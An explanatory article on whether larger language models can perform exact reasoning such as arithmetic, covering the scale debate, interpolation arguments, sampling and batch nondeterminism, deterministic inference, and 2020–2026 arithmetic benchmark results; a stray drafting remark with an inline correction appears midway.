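# Whether larger language models can carry out exact reasoning reliably

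## What would exact reasoning by a language model be, and why was it doubted?

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. ChatGPT and similar assistants run on such models. They write fluent prose, translate and summarise, tasks in which many different outputs are good enough. Arithmetic, counting and running an algorithm are stricter, because a rule determines every step and anything else is wrong. Since about 2019, researchers and bloggers have argued over whether a larger model, trained on more text, would also become reliable at these tasks, or whether prediction from examples is the wrong approach to them.

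### How a language model produces text

The model reads and writes tokens, which may be words, parts of words or groups of digits. Its vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens or more, and the model turns each token it reads into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, of which GPT-3, announced by OpenAI in 2020, has 96. In each layer, a mechanism called attention copies information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, in proportions that depend on what those positions contain. In "Janelle ate some ice cream, because", attention can carry information from "Janelle" to "because", where the next word is a pronoun. A small neural network then transforms the result at each position separately. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Researchers call this design a transformer and one run through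 its layers a forward pass.

To generate longer text, the surrounding software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and starts another forward pass. An answer of a hundred tokens takes about a hundred passes. Each pass goes through the same number of layers, whether the next token is a comma or the last digit of a long product.

Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers that control this process. A training program feeds the model real text, checks how much probability it gave to the token that came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to raise that probability. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, so a token given a probability of one half has a loss of one bit, and a token given 1 in 1,024 has a loss of ten bits. The formula is the same for every token, so giving a low probability to the correct digit adds no more loss than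 giving the same probability to a synonym that the text happened to use.

### Exact tasks, and what "deterministic" can mean

An exact task is one in which a rule fixes the one correct output for each input. Multiplication is an example: 47 × 36 is 1,692, and an answer of 1,682 is wrong even though only one digit differs. Summarising a landlord's letter is not an exact task, because thousands of summaries would do. The reader loses nothing if the model writes "rent goes up in May" instead of "the rent will rise from May", so a model that spreads its probability over both phrasings is working as it should. When it multiplies, however, it has to put nearly all its probability on the correct token at each place.

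How hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how early a model learns it. GPT-3 needed more scale to learn fairly simple arithmetic than to translate well between many pairs of languages. *gpt-4 prediction*, a blog post written before GPT-4 came out, attributes this mismatch to the general unpredictability of which abilities appear with scale, and when.

People often call arithmetic deterministic and language models probabilistic. "Deterministic" can mean three different things here. It may mean that the task has one correct answer. It may mean that the machine always gives the same output for the same input, even if that output is wrong. A program that always prints 1,700 for 47 × 36 is deterministic in this sense, although the correct answer is 1,692. Or it may mean that one rule handles inputs of any size. Long multiplication, for example, works for both two-digit and two-hundred-digit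 numbers. A system can have either of the last two properties without the other. A printed table of products up to 99 × 99 never changes and is always right within its range, but it doesn't include 100 × 100. A tired clerk who knows long multiplication has the general rule but sometimes makes mistakes, and may give different answers on two attempts.

Early doubts about language models were mostly about whether they had learned any general rule. Randomness in picking tokens matters less here, because an operator can set the software to always take the most probable token, and that token may still be wrong.

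### The argument over scale

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters. Constantin (2019), in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, noticed that its sample texts looked normal when she skimmed them but contradicted themselves when she read with focus. Unicorns named for their distinctive horn had four horns each in the next sentence, and morning mist cleared as the day turned to dusk. She argued that much human talk also relies on familiar associations, and that GPT-2 could match a person on autopilot. She thought effortful attention and explicit reasoning were generally beyond the machine learning of the day. Exact tasks require more than autopilot, even when people do them.

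The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus drew a harsher conclusion in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in January 2020. He had GPT-2 continue short passages that called for a little counting or logic. GPT-2 wrote that two trophies and then another made five, and that four plates with one cookie on each made 24 cookies. Given "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C", it continued "Therefore A is bigger than B". Its answers were nearly always of the right kind, such as a number where a number belonged, but the number was often wrong and changed from one trial to the next. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had said that perfect prediction of the next word would amount to understanding. Marcus answered that prediction is only one component of understanding, and that keeping track of what has happened to objects is another.

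A month later, in *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) called this pattern "pointillistic" intelligence. A system with such intelligence works in many cases but fails, somewhat unpredictably, in others that look much the same. He thought more data and computing power would not fix this without structured internal models of the world and operations on symbols.

According to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), most AI researchers before the 2020s looked for progress in new architectures, but the discovery of scaling laws changed their minds. These laws are statistical regularities that link a model's performance to its parameters, data and training computation. GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and its loss fell about as the laws had predicted.

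*The Scaling Hypothesis* (Gwern, 2020) argues that a language model whose loss keeps falling should eventually learn to reason. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning how often each letter occurs cuts that to around 5, and learning spelling and punctuation cuts it to 3 or 4. At about 2, the sentences begin to make sense. Later gains are tiny. Always choosing the right pronoun for Janelle, instead of picking "he" or "she" at random, lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Avoiding the contradiction of a character who is alive and, ten sentences later, dead lowers it by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. People predict text with a loss of roughly 0.7 bits per character. On this account, a model learns logic, causality and consistency last, because they make up the small gap that remains after it has learned everything easier, and it must learn them for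 its loss to keep falling.

This explanation accounts well for how a model can be fluent but unable to count. If it is right, exact reasoning also depends on a very faint training signal. Gwern saw the danger that learning it might take more text than exists, or that a model might keep learning surface facts indefinitely.

In *My Bet*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) tested a newer version of GPT-3 on the prompts that GPT-2 had failed. He counted between five and seven of the nine answers as correct, depending on how strictly he graded, including those about the trophies and the cookies. On six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, the newer version scored four and a half points. He expected the pattern to continue, with Marcus listing trivial failures and a bigger model of the same kind then getting them right. Alexander allowed that such models might still lack some ingredient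 that people have, but said that none of the published failures made it possible to identify what it was.

In his reply of the same year, *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus conceded that the chance of a right answer on any given example had gone up, but denied that the underlying problem had changed. He offered to bet that he and his co-author Ernest Davis would find plenty of failures in GPT-4 within a day. Davis made the more technical objection that Alexander had retested only questions the older model got wrong, so he could not have found any on which the newer model did worse.

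Alexander and Marcus disagreed about less than it seemed. A model that gets one easy question in fifty wrong, where its predecessor got one in three wrong, fits Alexander's forecast and is still unreliable in Marcus's sense. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist had already described this middle case in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), after reading tens of thousands of samples from models of many sizes. Larger models made sense for longer before failing, "and they fall exactly as hard." This was partly because the loss penalises the worst predictions most heavily, which spreads a model's capacity over everything at once. The model's competence at a given skill therefore rises gradually, say from 10% to 11%, where a child would suddenly get the idea. GPT-3's arithmetic was the only exception nostalgebraist knew of at the time.

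A test score therefore means something different for a model than for a pupil. A pupil who gets half marks in mathematics has probably learned half the material, but a model with the same score may be able to do every problem and miss half of them at random, or miss those worded "solve for X" when "find X" would have worked. The same essay also warns critics that a bare prompt may understate what a model can compute, because training rewards the model for continuing a text as its writer would, mistakes included. For example, GPT-3 completed Alexander's prompt "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", but answered English when he asked outright for the likely first language of someone from Trenton.

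### Interpolation

Critics who listed language models' mistakes also had two arguments for why making the models larger could not help. One was that neural networks interpolate between examples and do not find the rule that produced them.

Marcus illustrated it with an experiment he had first published in 1998. A small network learns to copy binary numbers, but all its training examples are even numbers, which end in 0. It copies new even numbers correctly, so 1110 gives 1110, but 1111 also gives 1110. Training adjusts each output unit's connections separately, and the last unit has only been trained to output 0. Adding layers and units made no difference. A person would infer the rule "copy the input" from a few examples. The network gives the same answer every time, and a correct answer exists, but it hasn't learned the rule. Marcus also mentioned a later system that added up ones correctly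 to a total of six but failed from seven onwards, and compared it to a program loop that nobody could trust past a count of six.

*How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, a forum post of January 2022, extended the argument to transformers. It argued that a deep network compresses its data into fewer dimensions and then connects the points with straight pieces, and that such a network never learns that its data follow y = x², however many parameters or data points it has. A network trained on values of x from 0 to 10 can be arbitrarily accurate within that range. If it continues in a straight line from the edge, it gives about 300 at x = 20, where the true value is 400, and the error grows as x increases further.

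The post's author discussed one known exception at length. In 2021 Power and colleagues trained small transformers on arithmetic operations and saw accuracy on unseen cases climb to 100%, in some runs long after the models had fitted their training examples. The post's author expected this effect, which Power and colleagues called grokking, to be rare, because the architecture must be able to express the algorithm easily and training must then happen to find it among the infinitely many functions that fit the same data. As evidence, the post cited an experiment by Springer and Kenyon on the Game of Life, in which a simple rule updates a grid of cells. They built a network that could represent the rule exactly and trained it on more than a million random boards. In its minimal form, the network did not learn to predict even two steps ahead.

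Gwern had answered the general argument before the post appeared. Tens of thousands of sums take less room to store in a network than a procedure for addition, so Gwern expected networks to memorise sums early in training. But no network has room for every sum in an internet's worth of text, and Gwern argued that at some point the simplest model that predicts the arithmetic "just is arithmetic." A commenter on the GPT-N post objected to the word "interpolation." Taken literally, the commenter argued, interpolation is impossible, since no training set comes near to filling the space of possible texts. If the network instead interpolates in an abstract space it has learned, it is unclear that this limits it much.

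I find… 

Correction: the stray words "I find…" just above are a drafting slip and should be deleted. The section continues here.

Marcus's copying network is weaker evidence about transformers than it looks, because a transformer applies the same weights at every position. It can therefore use what it learns about copying a digit in one position at other positions, which Marcus's network could not do. The Game of Life result is harder to dismiss because it distinguishes what a network can represent from what it learns in training.

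### Circuits and programs

The other argument concerns the form of the computation. An electronic circuit for adding eight-digit numbers has no wires for a ninth digit, but a program can add numbers of any length because its variables can stand for any digit and its loop runs as often as the input requires. Marcus attributed the dependability of ordinary software to this generality. The equation y = x + 2 covers every number because x can stand for any number, and a processor's instruction for shifting bits works the same whether or not anyone has used it before.

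*Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, a forum post from the early months of ChatGPT, applied the distinction to language models. It argues that most neural networks resemble circuits, and that it is hard to see how anything could reason at a human level without variables. It connects this to the philosopher Jerry Fodor's thesis that anyone who can think of a blue block on a red block can also think of a red block on a blue one, which suggests that thoughts, like sentences, have parts that recombine by rule. The post's working test of understanding is whether a system gives roughly the right output for any input, or only for inputs like those in training, as it would if it had memorised the problem. A child who knows the tricks for multiplying by 0, 1 and 11 can pass some arithmetic tests without understanding multiplication. The post's author collected these objections without endorsing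 them all, and thought none of them was a strong refutation.

A commenter objected that the argument would also rule out reasoning by people, since human brains have a finite size and a finite set of connections. The commenter added that a model can run a program by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and reading them back. The author answered that a desktop computer is also finite and still runs programs. In the author's view, reasoning depends on which wiring the learning process produces, and gradual adjustment of weights seemed unlikely to produce the right kind. The author conceded that chains of thought and attention brought networks closer to reasoning with variables, though perhaps not close enough.

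That concession matters because the comparison with a circuit fits a single forward pass much better than it fits a model generating text. A single pass has a fixed number of layers, but generation repeats the pass and can use the growing text as memory. It was less clear whether models of the time used that memory well. One participant in the same discussion said ChatGPT could multiply four-digit numbers by writing out its reasoning. Another tried it on 1024 × 2047, and its first steps were correct but its final answer was far off. A second attempt produced a different wrong answer.

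### What evidence could settle it

Both camps expected scores on a fixed list of questions to rise, so those scores cannot show which camp is right. Inputs beyond the training range are a better test. If a model has learned the rule for addition, it should stay accurate as the numbers get longer, apart from occasional slips. If it interpolates, its accuracy should drop near the limit of its training range, and making the model larger should only shift the drop to longer numbers. Long numbers suit this test because a model cannot have memorized all the sums. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, far more than any training set could contain.

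The errors that remain as models get larger also help show whether a model is applying a rule. Someone who applies a rule makes more mistakes on sums with many carries, but does equally well whether the question is about cookies or trophies. Errors that depend on the wording, or on how common the answer is in ordinary text, suggest association. Researchers can also look inside the network, which matters because a large enough collection of special cases and a true algorithm may give the same answers on every test anyone has time to run. And they can compare direct answers with answers that follow a chain of thought. If only the chain-of-thought answers stay accurate on long inputs, then the forward pass has learned the single steps, and the model relies on the text it writes to repeat them as a procedure.

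## Why can the same question get different answers?

In theory, a forward pass is fixed arithmetic, so the same text and parameters always give the same probabilities. Most of the variation that users notice comes afterwards, when the software samples one token from those probabilities. The rest comes from rounding in the arithmetic, which on a busy server depends on how many other people are using it.

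### Sampling and temperature

The last layer of the network gives each token in the vocabulary a raw score, which can be any number, positive or negative. The software divides every score by a setting called the temperature, T, and then converts the results into probabilities. A token with score z gets the probability

p = e^(z/T) ÷ (the sum of e^(z/T) over all tokens)

Suppose a model is working out 47 × 36, which is 1,692, and has written "1,6" so far. Suppose also that only three tokens have any real chance of coming next, with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

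| Next token | Score | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% | 100% |
| 82 | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% | 0% |
| 72 | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% | 0% |

At temperature 1, a lead of one point makes "92" about 2.7 times as likely as "82". Halving the temperature doubles the lead and raises the ratio to about 7.4. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score, which engineers call greedy decoding. With these scores, the model gets the product wrong a third of the time at temperature 1, 13% of the time at 0.5 and never at 0.

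Even the random draws are repeatable in principle. The software takes them from a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, point out that a run with a fixed seed is fully reproducible if the model, input, settings and numerical environment also stay the same. Users of hosted models rarely control all of these. Microsoft lets users set a seed for the OpenAI models it hosts, but it promises only to try to make answers repeatable, and warns that they may still vary, especially long ones.

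Setting the temperature to 0 used to be standard advice for getting consistent answers, but many hosted models no longer allow it. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* recommended leaving the temperature at 1.0, because lower values could cause looping or worse results on complex mathematics. From Gemini 3.6 Flash onwards, Google ignores the setting, and it plans to reject requests that include it. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* describes the same change for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user who tried 0.1 with GPT-5 nano got an error saying the model accepts only the default of 1. People who run open-weight models on their own machines can still use greedy decoding.

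### Rounding on a shared server

Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but not all of the variation. Computers store the numbers inside a model in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so a sum can depend on the order in which its terms are added. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different results for 1,230 + 4 + 4 + 4. If it adds the 4s one at a time, it rounds 1,234 back to 1,230 each time and ends with 1,230. If it adds the numbers in pairs, 1,230 + 4 rounds to 1,230 and 4 + 4 gives 8, so the total is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. The exact sum is 1,242. BF16, a 16-bit format in which many language models run, keeps even fewer digits, between two and three in decimal terms.

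Until 2025, the usual explanation for varying output was that the thousands of parallel units in a graphics processor (GPU) finish in an unpredictable order. Horace He tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab. When he multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit every time. According to He, the order of addition in a normal forward pass never depends on which unit finishes first.

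He traced the variation to batching. For efficiency, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU, called kernels, divide the work differently depending on the size of the batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. When one request is running, the kernel gives two numbers each to two parts of the GPU and then combines the results, as (a + b) + (c + d). When four requests are running, each part has enough to do without splitting any sum, so it adds a + b + c + d in order. On the three-digit machine, the two methods give 1,240 and 1,230. No text passes from one user's request into another's. The server would give the same results if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but no single user can see or control what the others send.

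Such differences usually don't affect the output, but they matter when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which one run gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another run of the same model on the same question gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. Greedy decoding then picks a different word in each run, and every later forward pass has a different text as input. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly the texts drift apart. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, wrote 512-token answers to 350 requests, first one at a time and then under ordinary batching. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most had almost no further stretch in common.

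Horace He's main experiment shows the same pattern. He asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, for 1,000 completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0, each 1,000 tokens long. He got 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City", both of which are true.

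On problems with a single right answer, the split can lower a model's score. Yuan and colleagues ran small models with greedy decoding under twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. One was a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the combinations. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point. Doing the arithmetic in 32 bits instead of 16 removed the variation on AIME and nearly all of it on the larger set.

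### Making output repeatable

Horace He rewrote the kernels to add in the same order whatever the batch size. The long sums in the forward pass occur in normalization, matrix multiplication and attention. For attention over 1,000 earlier tokens, an ordinary kernel might split them into four pieces of 250 or into a different number of pieces, depending on how busy the GPU is. The new kernel always cuts pieces of 256, leaving a last one of 232. With these "batch-invariant" kernels, all 1,000 Feynman completions were identical. They were also slower. In a separate test on one GPU, a smaller Qwen model took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 short requests with standard kernels and 55 with the new ones, or 42 with an improved attention kernel.

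SGLang, one of the two most widely used open-source programs for running language models, added a mode based on this idea within two weeks. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes it. The mode is still off by default, but when it is on, the same seed gives the same text even at temperatures above 0. The other program, vLLM, has a similar mode. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* labels it as beta and lists the tested models.

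Much of the research in 2026 is on making deterministic output faster. Gond and colleagues found that in SGLang, when one request in eleven asked for deterministic output, the whole server's throughput fell by 56%, because every request in the batch had to use the slow kernels. Their system, LLM-42, generates text at full speed, then recomputes it in fixed-size blocks and discards whatever doesn't match. More than half of the requests needed no correction. CoRun keeps the fast kernels but holds the batch size constant. It processes each prompt alone, then fills the batch with dummy entries while generating the answers. Its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of batch-invariant kernels. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that variation returns because the software switches between kernels as the load changes.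 Fixing the choice in advance made each token take only 4% to 17% longer than normal, while the built-in deterministic modes took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long.

Deterministic modes don't guarantee identical results in every case. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared the scores that vLLM and SGLang computed for identical text under different conditions, such as different batches or a prompt processed in pieces. For Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode produced bit-identical scores every time. For Google's Gemma 3 4B, which is not on vLLM's list of tested models, both programs' deterministic modes produced mismatches in every kind of test. Qin and colleagues built a server with a machine-checked proof that such conditions can't change the scores, but the server is slower than the standard modes. Moving the model to another type of GPU can still change the results,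 a problem that *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) addresses with a system named ReproFuse.

Answers can also differ because the input changes, which no kernel can prevent. Chat software may add search results, the date or notes from earlier conversations to a question before the model reads it. Hydari and Iqbal note that setting a seed doesn't stop a webpage from changing.

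### Repeatable is not the same as correct

If the first two scores in the multiplication example were swapped, so that "82" had 2 and "92" had 1, the model would write the wrong answer, 1,682, every time at temperature 0. At temperature 1, it would be right in a quarter of its attempts. Temperature 0 also hides how close the scores were, because the model picks the highest-scoring token whether it leads by a little or a lot.

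Xin and colleagues measured this by giving 1,319 school-level word problems to a mid-sized Qwen model at temperature 0 under three levels of server load. With standard settings, the wording changed with the load on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33. The model got between 79 and 83 problems wrong, depending on the load. In SGLang's deterministic mode, it produced the same text at every load and got the same 84 problems wrong each time. The difference in accuracy between the two modes is too small to mean anything.

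Qin and colleagues' formal definition of deterministic inference requires identical scores for identical requests. They too state that a system can meet this definition while performing a different computation from the one specified by the model.

A procedure can also be random and almost always right. The Miller–Rabin test, which cryptographic software uses to find large prime numbers, checks a number against randomly chosen ones. A prime always passes, but a number that isn't prime has at most a one-in-four chance of passing a single round and less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing twenty independent rounds. Two runs use different random numbers but almost always give the same, correct answer.

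The test is reliable because the one-in-four limit has been proved for every number, whereas no similar proof exists for a language model's samples. If the model's parameters make "82" the most likely answer, drawing more samples mostly produces more 82s, and voting over them helps only when the correct answer is the most common one.

### What repeatable output is good for

A programmer who can't reproduce a failure has trouble finding its cause and telling whether a repair worked. Deterministic output lets the programmer replay the exact request that went wrong, even if the fault appeared only on a crowded server. It also makes comparisons between models cleaner, though a single repeatable run still gives only one of the results that slightly different rounding could have produced. Yuan and colleagues recommend averaging several sampled runs and reporting the spread, or using 32-bit arithmetic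 for a single greedy run.

Auditors can also use deterministic inference. With the same model, software and hardware, they can rerun a request and check whether the provider's answer matches bit for bit. On an ordinary server, a mismatch might only be due to rounding. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), a paper on variation in token probabilities, describes earlier work that compared deterministic outputs to detect whether a provider had switched to a cheaper or less precise version of a model.

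Repeatable arithmetic during training can also lead to better answers. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program scores them, and the training software makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. One program usually writes the answers and another recalculates their probabilities for training. If the two round differently, the training software adjusts a slightly different model from the one that wrote the answers. In an experiment by He, this mismatch made the model's scores collapse partway through training. Making the two programs agree to the last bit prevented the collapse, as did a standard statistical correction for the mismatch.

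Xin and colleagues repeated the comparison with a small reasoning model and a training recipe already known to collapse. With standard software, the average reward fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500, and accuracy on AIME 2024 dropped from 29.2% to 8.5%. With matching arithmetic, training stayed stable through step 600 and the reward reached 0.843.

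## How has exact calculation improved as models grew?

In 2020, OpenAI researchers tested GPT-3 on several kinds of arithmetic, with 2,000 random problems of each kind. The prompt included some solved examples, and the model had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. Its accuracy on addition was 100% for two-digit numbers, 80% for three digits, about 25% for four and under 10% for five. Its accuracy on two-digit multiplication was 29%.

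Size made a large difference. The next-largest model in the same family, with 13 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, got two-digit additions and subtractions right only half the time and scored below 10% on every other kind of calculation. The solved examples also helped. Without them, GPT-3's score on four-digit addition fell from 25.5% to 4%.

GPT-3 had probably not memorised the answers. When researchers searched its training text for the three-digit problems in the test, they found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and two of the 2,000 subtractions. Many of its wrong answers also looked like missed carries. But it had not learned a rule that works at any length. It got 80% of three-digit sums right, which would mean about 93% accuracy per digit. If that accuracy had stayed the same for longer numbers, it would have got about 74% of four-digit sums and 69% of five-digit sums right.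 Its real scores were far lower, so each digit must have become harder as the numbers grew. GPT-3's tokens may be part of the reason, since they often cover several digits and split long numbers unevenly.

### Sudden jumps and all-or-nothing scoring

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. GPT-3's two-digit addition seems to fit, because accuracy rose from about half to 100% in one step up in model size.

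A year later, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jump comes from the scoring. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right 3% of the time. At 70% per digit it gets 17% of answers right, at 90% it gets 59%, and at 99% it gets 95%. Accuracy per digit can therefore improve steadily while the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes how Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models of different sizes. They rescored the answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens that would have to change to reach the correct answer. On two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, performance then rose smoothly with size.

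According to the survey, counting wrong tokens is probably not a sensible way to grade arithmetic. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724. An answer of 2,724 has only one wrong token but is off by 7,000.

Partial credit doesn't always smooth out a jump, either. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports how models scored on two large sets of multiple-choice exam questions at many points during training. Accuracy and two continuous measures, including the probability the model gave to the right choice, started to improve only once the training loss had fallen below a certain level. These were exam questions and not sums, so Schaeffer and colleagues' result for arithmetic still stands. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) treats this threshold as a sign that the dispute is also about what a score shows about mastery of the task.

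Single-token probabilities and whole-answer accuracy are both useful scores for exact tasks. The probabilities are useful for forecasting the next model because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, they tend to follow a smooth curve as models grow. Whole-answer accuracy matters to someone who needs the sum, since they can't use an answer that is mostly right. The smooth curve is also less reassuring than it seems, because going from 90% to 99% accuracy per digit means eliminating nine in ten errors.

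### Direct answers in 2026

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models on 1,000 four-digit multiplications, giving them ten solved examples and an instruction to answer immediately. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B got 99.3% right, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 98.5% and Google's Gemini 3 Flash 96.0%, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 71.8% and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.2 got 33.2%. Baherwani and colleagues also report, without detailed figures, that most models solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications this way, and that the leading models they knew of could not solve five-digit ones.

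A high score on one kind of calculation did not guarantee a high score on another. The same models also had to evaluate expressions with five to seven nested operations on numbers between −99 and 99. A shorter example is ((1 + 3) − (the remainder of 15 ÷ 7)) × 2. Qwen3.5-397B, the best at multiplication, got 18.9% of these expressions right, while GPT-5.5 got 99.8% and Gemini 3 Flash got 51.0%.

Baherwani and colleagues warn against reading their results as a ranking. They accessed Qwen3.5-397B through an outside service, and when they ran it on their own machines, it scored 90.6% on the same multiplications. Without solved examples, it scored zero. The model can multiply after seeing ten examples, so the zero mostly reflects the prompt rather than an inability to multiply.

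The researchers couldn't force GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 to start with the answer, and they discarded any reply in which a model wrote out steps. Models write out steps more often on hard problems, so the remaining problems may be easier. This probably matters little for GPT-5.5's multiplication, because the reported margin of error is about what nearly 1,000 answers would produce.

The paper's main experiment shows that the accuracy of a direct answer can depend on the surrounding text. The researchers inserted the numbers from 1 to 100 between the question and the answer, the same for every problem. This filler contains no information about the product, but it gives the network more positions at which to compute. Claude Opus 4.5's multiplication score rose from 71.8% to 81.8%, and GPT-5.5's rose from 98.5% to 100%. GPT-5.2 and GLM-5, a Chinese open model, did slightly worse with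 the filler. Extra calculation may not fully explain the gains, because in one test on an older Qwen model, the filler still helped when the researchers blocked it from receiving any information about the question.

### Longer numbers, with and without written reasoning

Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested slightly older models on much longer numbers. The numbers had up to 15 significant digits and ranged from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. Each task had 500 problems, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched to 15 significant digits. They ran several models twice, once with the least written reasoning the settings allowed and once with the most.

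| Model | Written reasoning | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication | Division | Tokens per multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | minimal | 76.6% | 14.2% | 6.6% | 21 |
| GPT-5 | maximal | 98.4% | 97.8% | 91.4% | 8,749 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | minimal | 82.2% | 20.6% | 21.8% | 101 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | maximal | 91.0% | 42.2% | 48.0% | 11,901 |
| Qwen3-235B | none | 64.4% | 18.2% | 15.6% | 22 |
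| Qwen3-235B | maximal | 92.0% | 64.2% | 47.0% | 5,789 |

GPT-5 got one multiplication in seven right without reasoning and nearly all of them right with it, but reasoning used about 400 times as many tokens. The score without reasoning probably overstates the model's ability, since the number of digits varied and some of the problems were short. Kreitner and colleagues couldn't rule out that the closed models used a hidden calculator, so they treat those models' results as upper bounds.

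Kreitner and colleagues also scored how many leading digits were correct before the first error. Their averages imply that when GPT-5 got a product wrong with minimal reasoning, it still had roughly the first three of 15 digits right. These wrong answers were therefore good estimates, close enough for many purposes.

### The zero-error horizon

Average accuracy also doesn't show which problems a model gets wrong. A model that gets 99% of products right might fail only on large numbers, or it might occasionally fail on products as small as 6 × 7. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) therefore proposes measuring the zero-error horizon, the largest problem size up to which a model makes no mistakes.

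Sato defines the size of a multiplication problem as the larger of its two factors. The tester fixes the model and the exact prompt, uses greedy decoding, and checks every product in order of size, starting with 1 × 1, then 1 × 2, 2 × 1 and 2 × 2, then every product whose larger factor is 3. If the first mistake comes at size 21, the horizon is 20, meaning the model got all 400 products up to 20 × 20 right.

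GPT-5.2's horizon was 126. It got 15,876 products right, including every two-digit one, before it answered 10,314 for 127 × 82, which is 10,414. This is a real advance on GPT-3, which missed most two-digit products. On other tasks, however, GPT-5.2 failed almost at once:

- Its horizon was 4 for deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even or odd number of 1s. It answered "odd" for 11000.
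- For deciding whether brackets are balanced, the horizon was 10. It accepted a string of 11 brackets, although an odd number of brackets can never balance.
- For finding the fewest colours that keep linked points in a network from sharing a colour, it was 4. On a network of five points, GPT-5.2 answered three where two were enough.

Writing out reasoning did not always help. GPT-5.2-Thinking, a reasoning model, often made the same mistake when Sato tested it on similar brackets in January 2026.

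A single error sets the horizon, so the measure is sensitive to mistakes but noisy for comparing models. Sato's results for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family show both the sensitivity and the noise. Sato measured the horizon with five wordings of the question, such as "What is the product of" and "Evaluate".

| Parameters | Horizon, original wording | Horizon, average of five wordings | Accuracy up to 99 × 99 |
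|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0 | 3.4 | 55.0% |
| 1.5 billion | 20 | 15.2 | 75.9% |
| 3 billion | 15 | 12.0 | 79.3% |
| 7 billion | 22 | 21.8 | 93.2% |
| 14 billion | 26 | 36.4 | 97.1% |
| 32 billion | 33 | 35.6 | 98.6% |
| 72 billion | 42 | 42.0 | 98.6% |

With the original wording, the horizon rose steadily from 7 billion parameters upwards. Averaged over five wordings, it rose sharply between 7 and 14 billion and then stayed flat until 72 billion. The 14-billion model's horizon ranged from 26 to 43 depending on how Sato worded the question. The 3-billion model had a shorter horizon than the 1.5-billion one, although it got more products right overall.

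### Memory or rules?

Sato infers that the small Qwen2.5 models mostly recall answers from training and that the larger ones increasingly calculate by rule. The models' first mistakes seem to fit this. The 1.5-billion-parameter model answers 42 for 1 × 21, as if it had recalled the answer to 2 × 21. The 32-billion-parameter model gives 1,006 for 34 × 29 instead of 986, an error a person might make in carrying.

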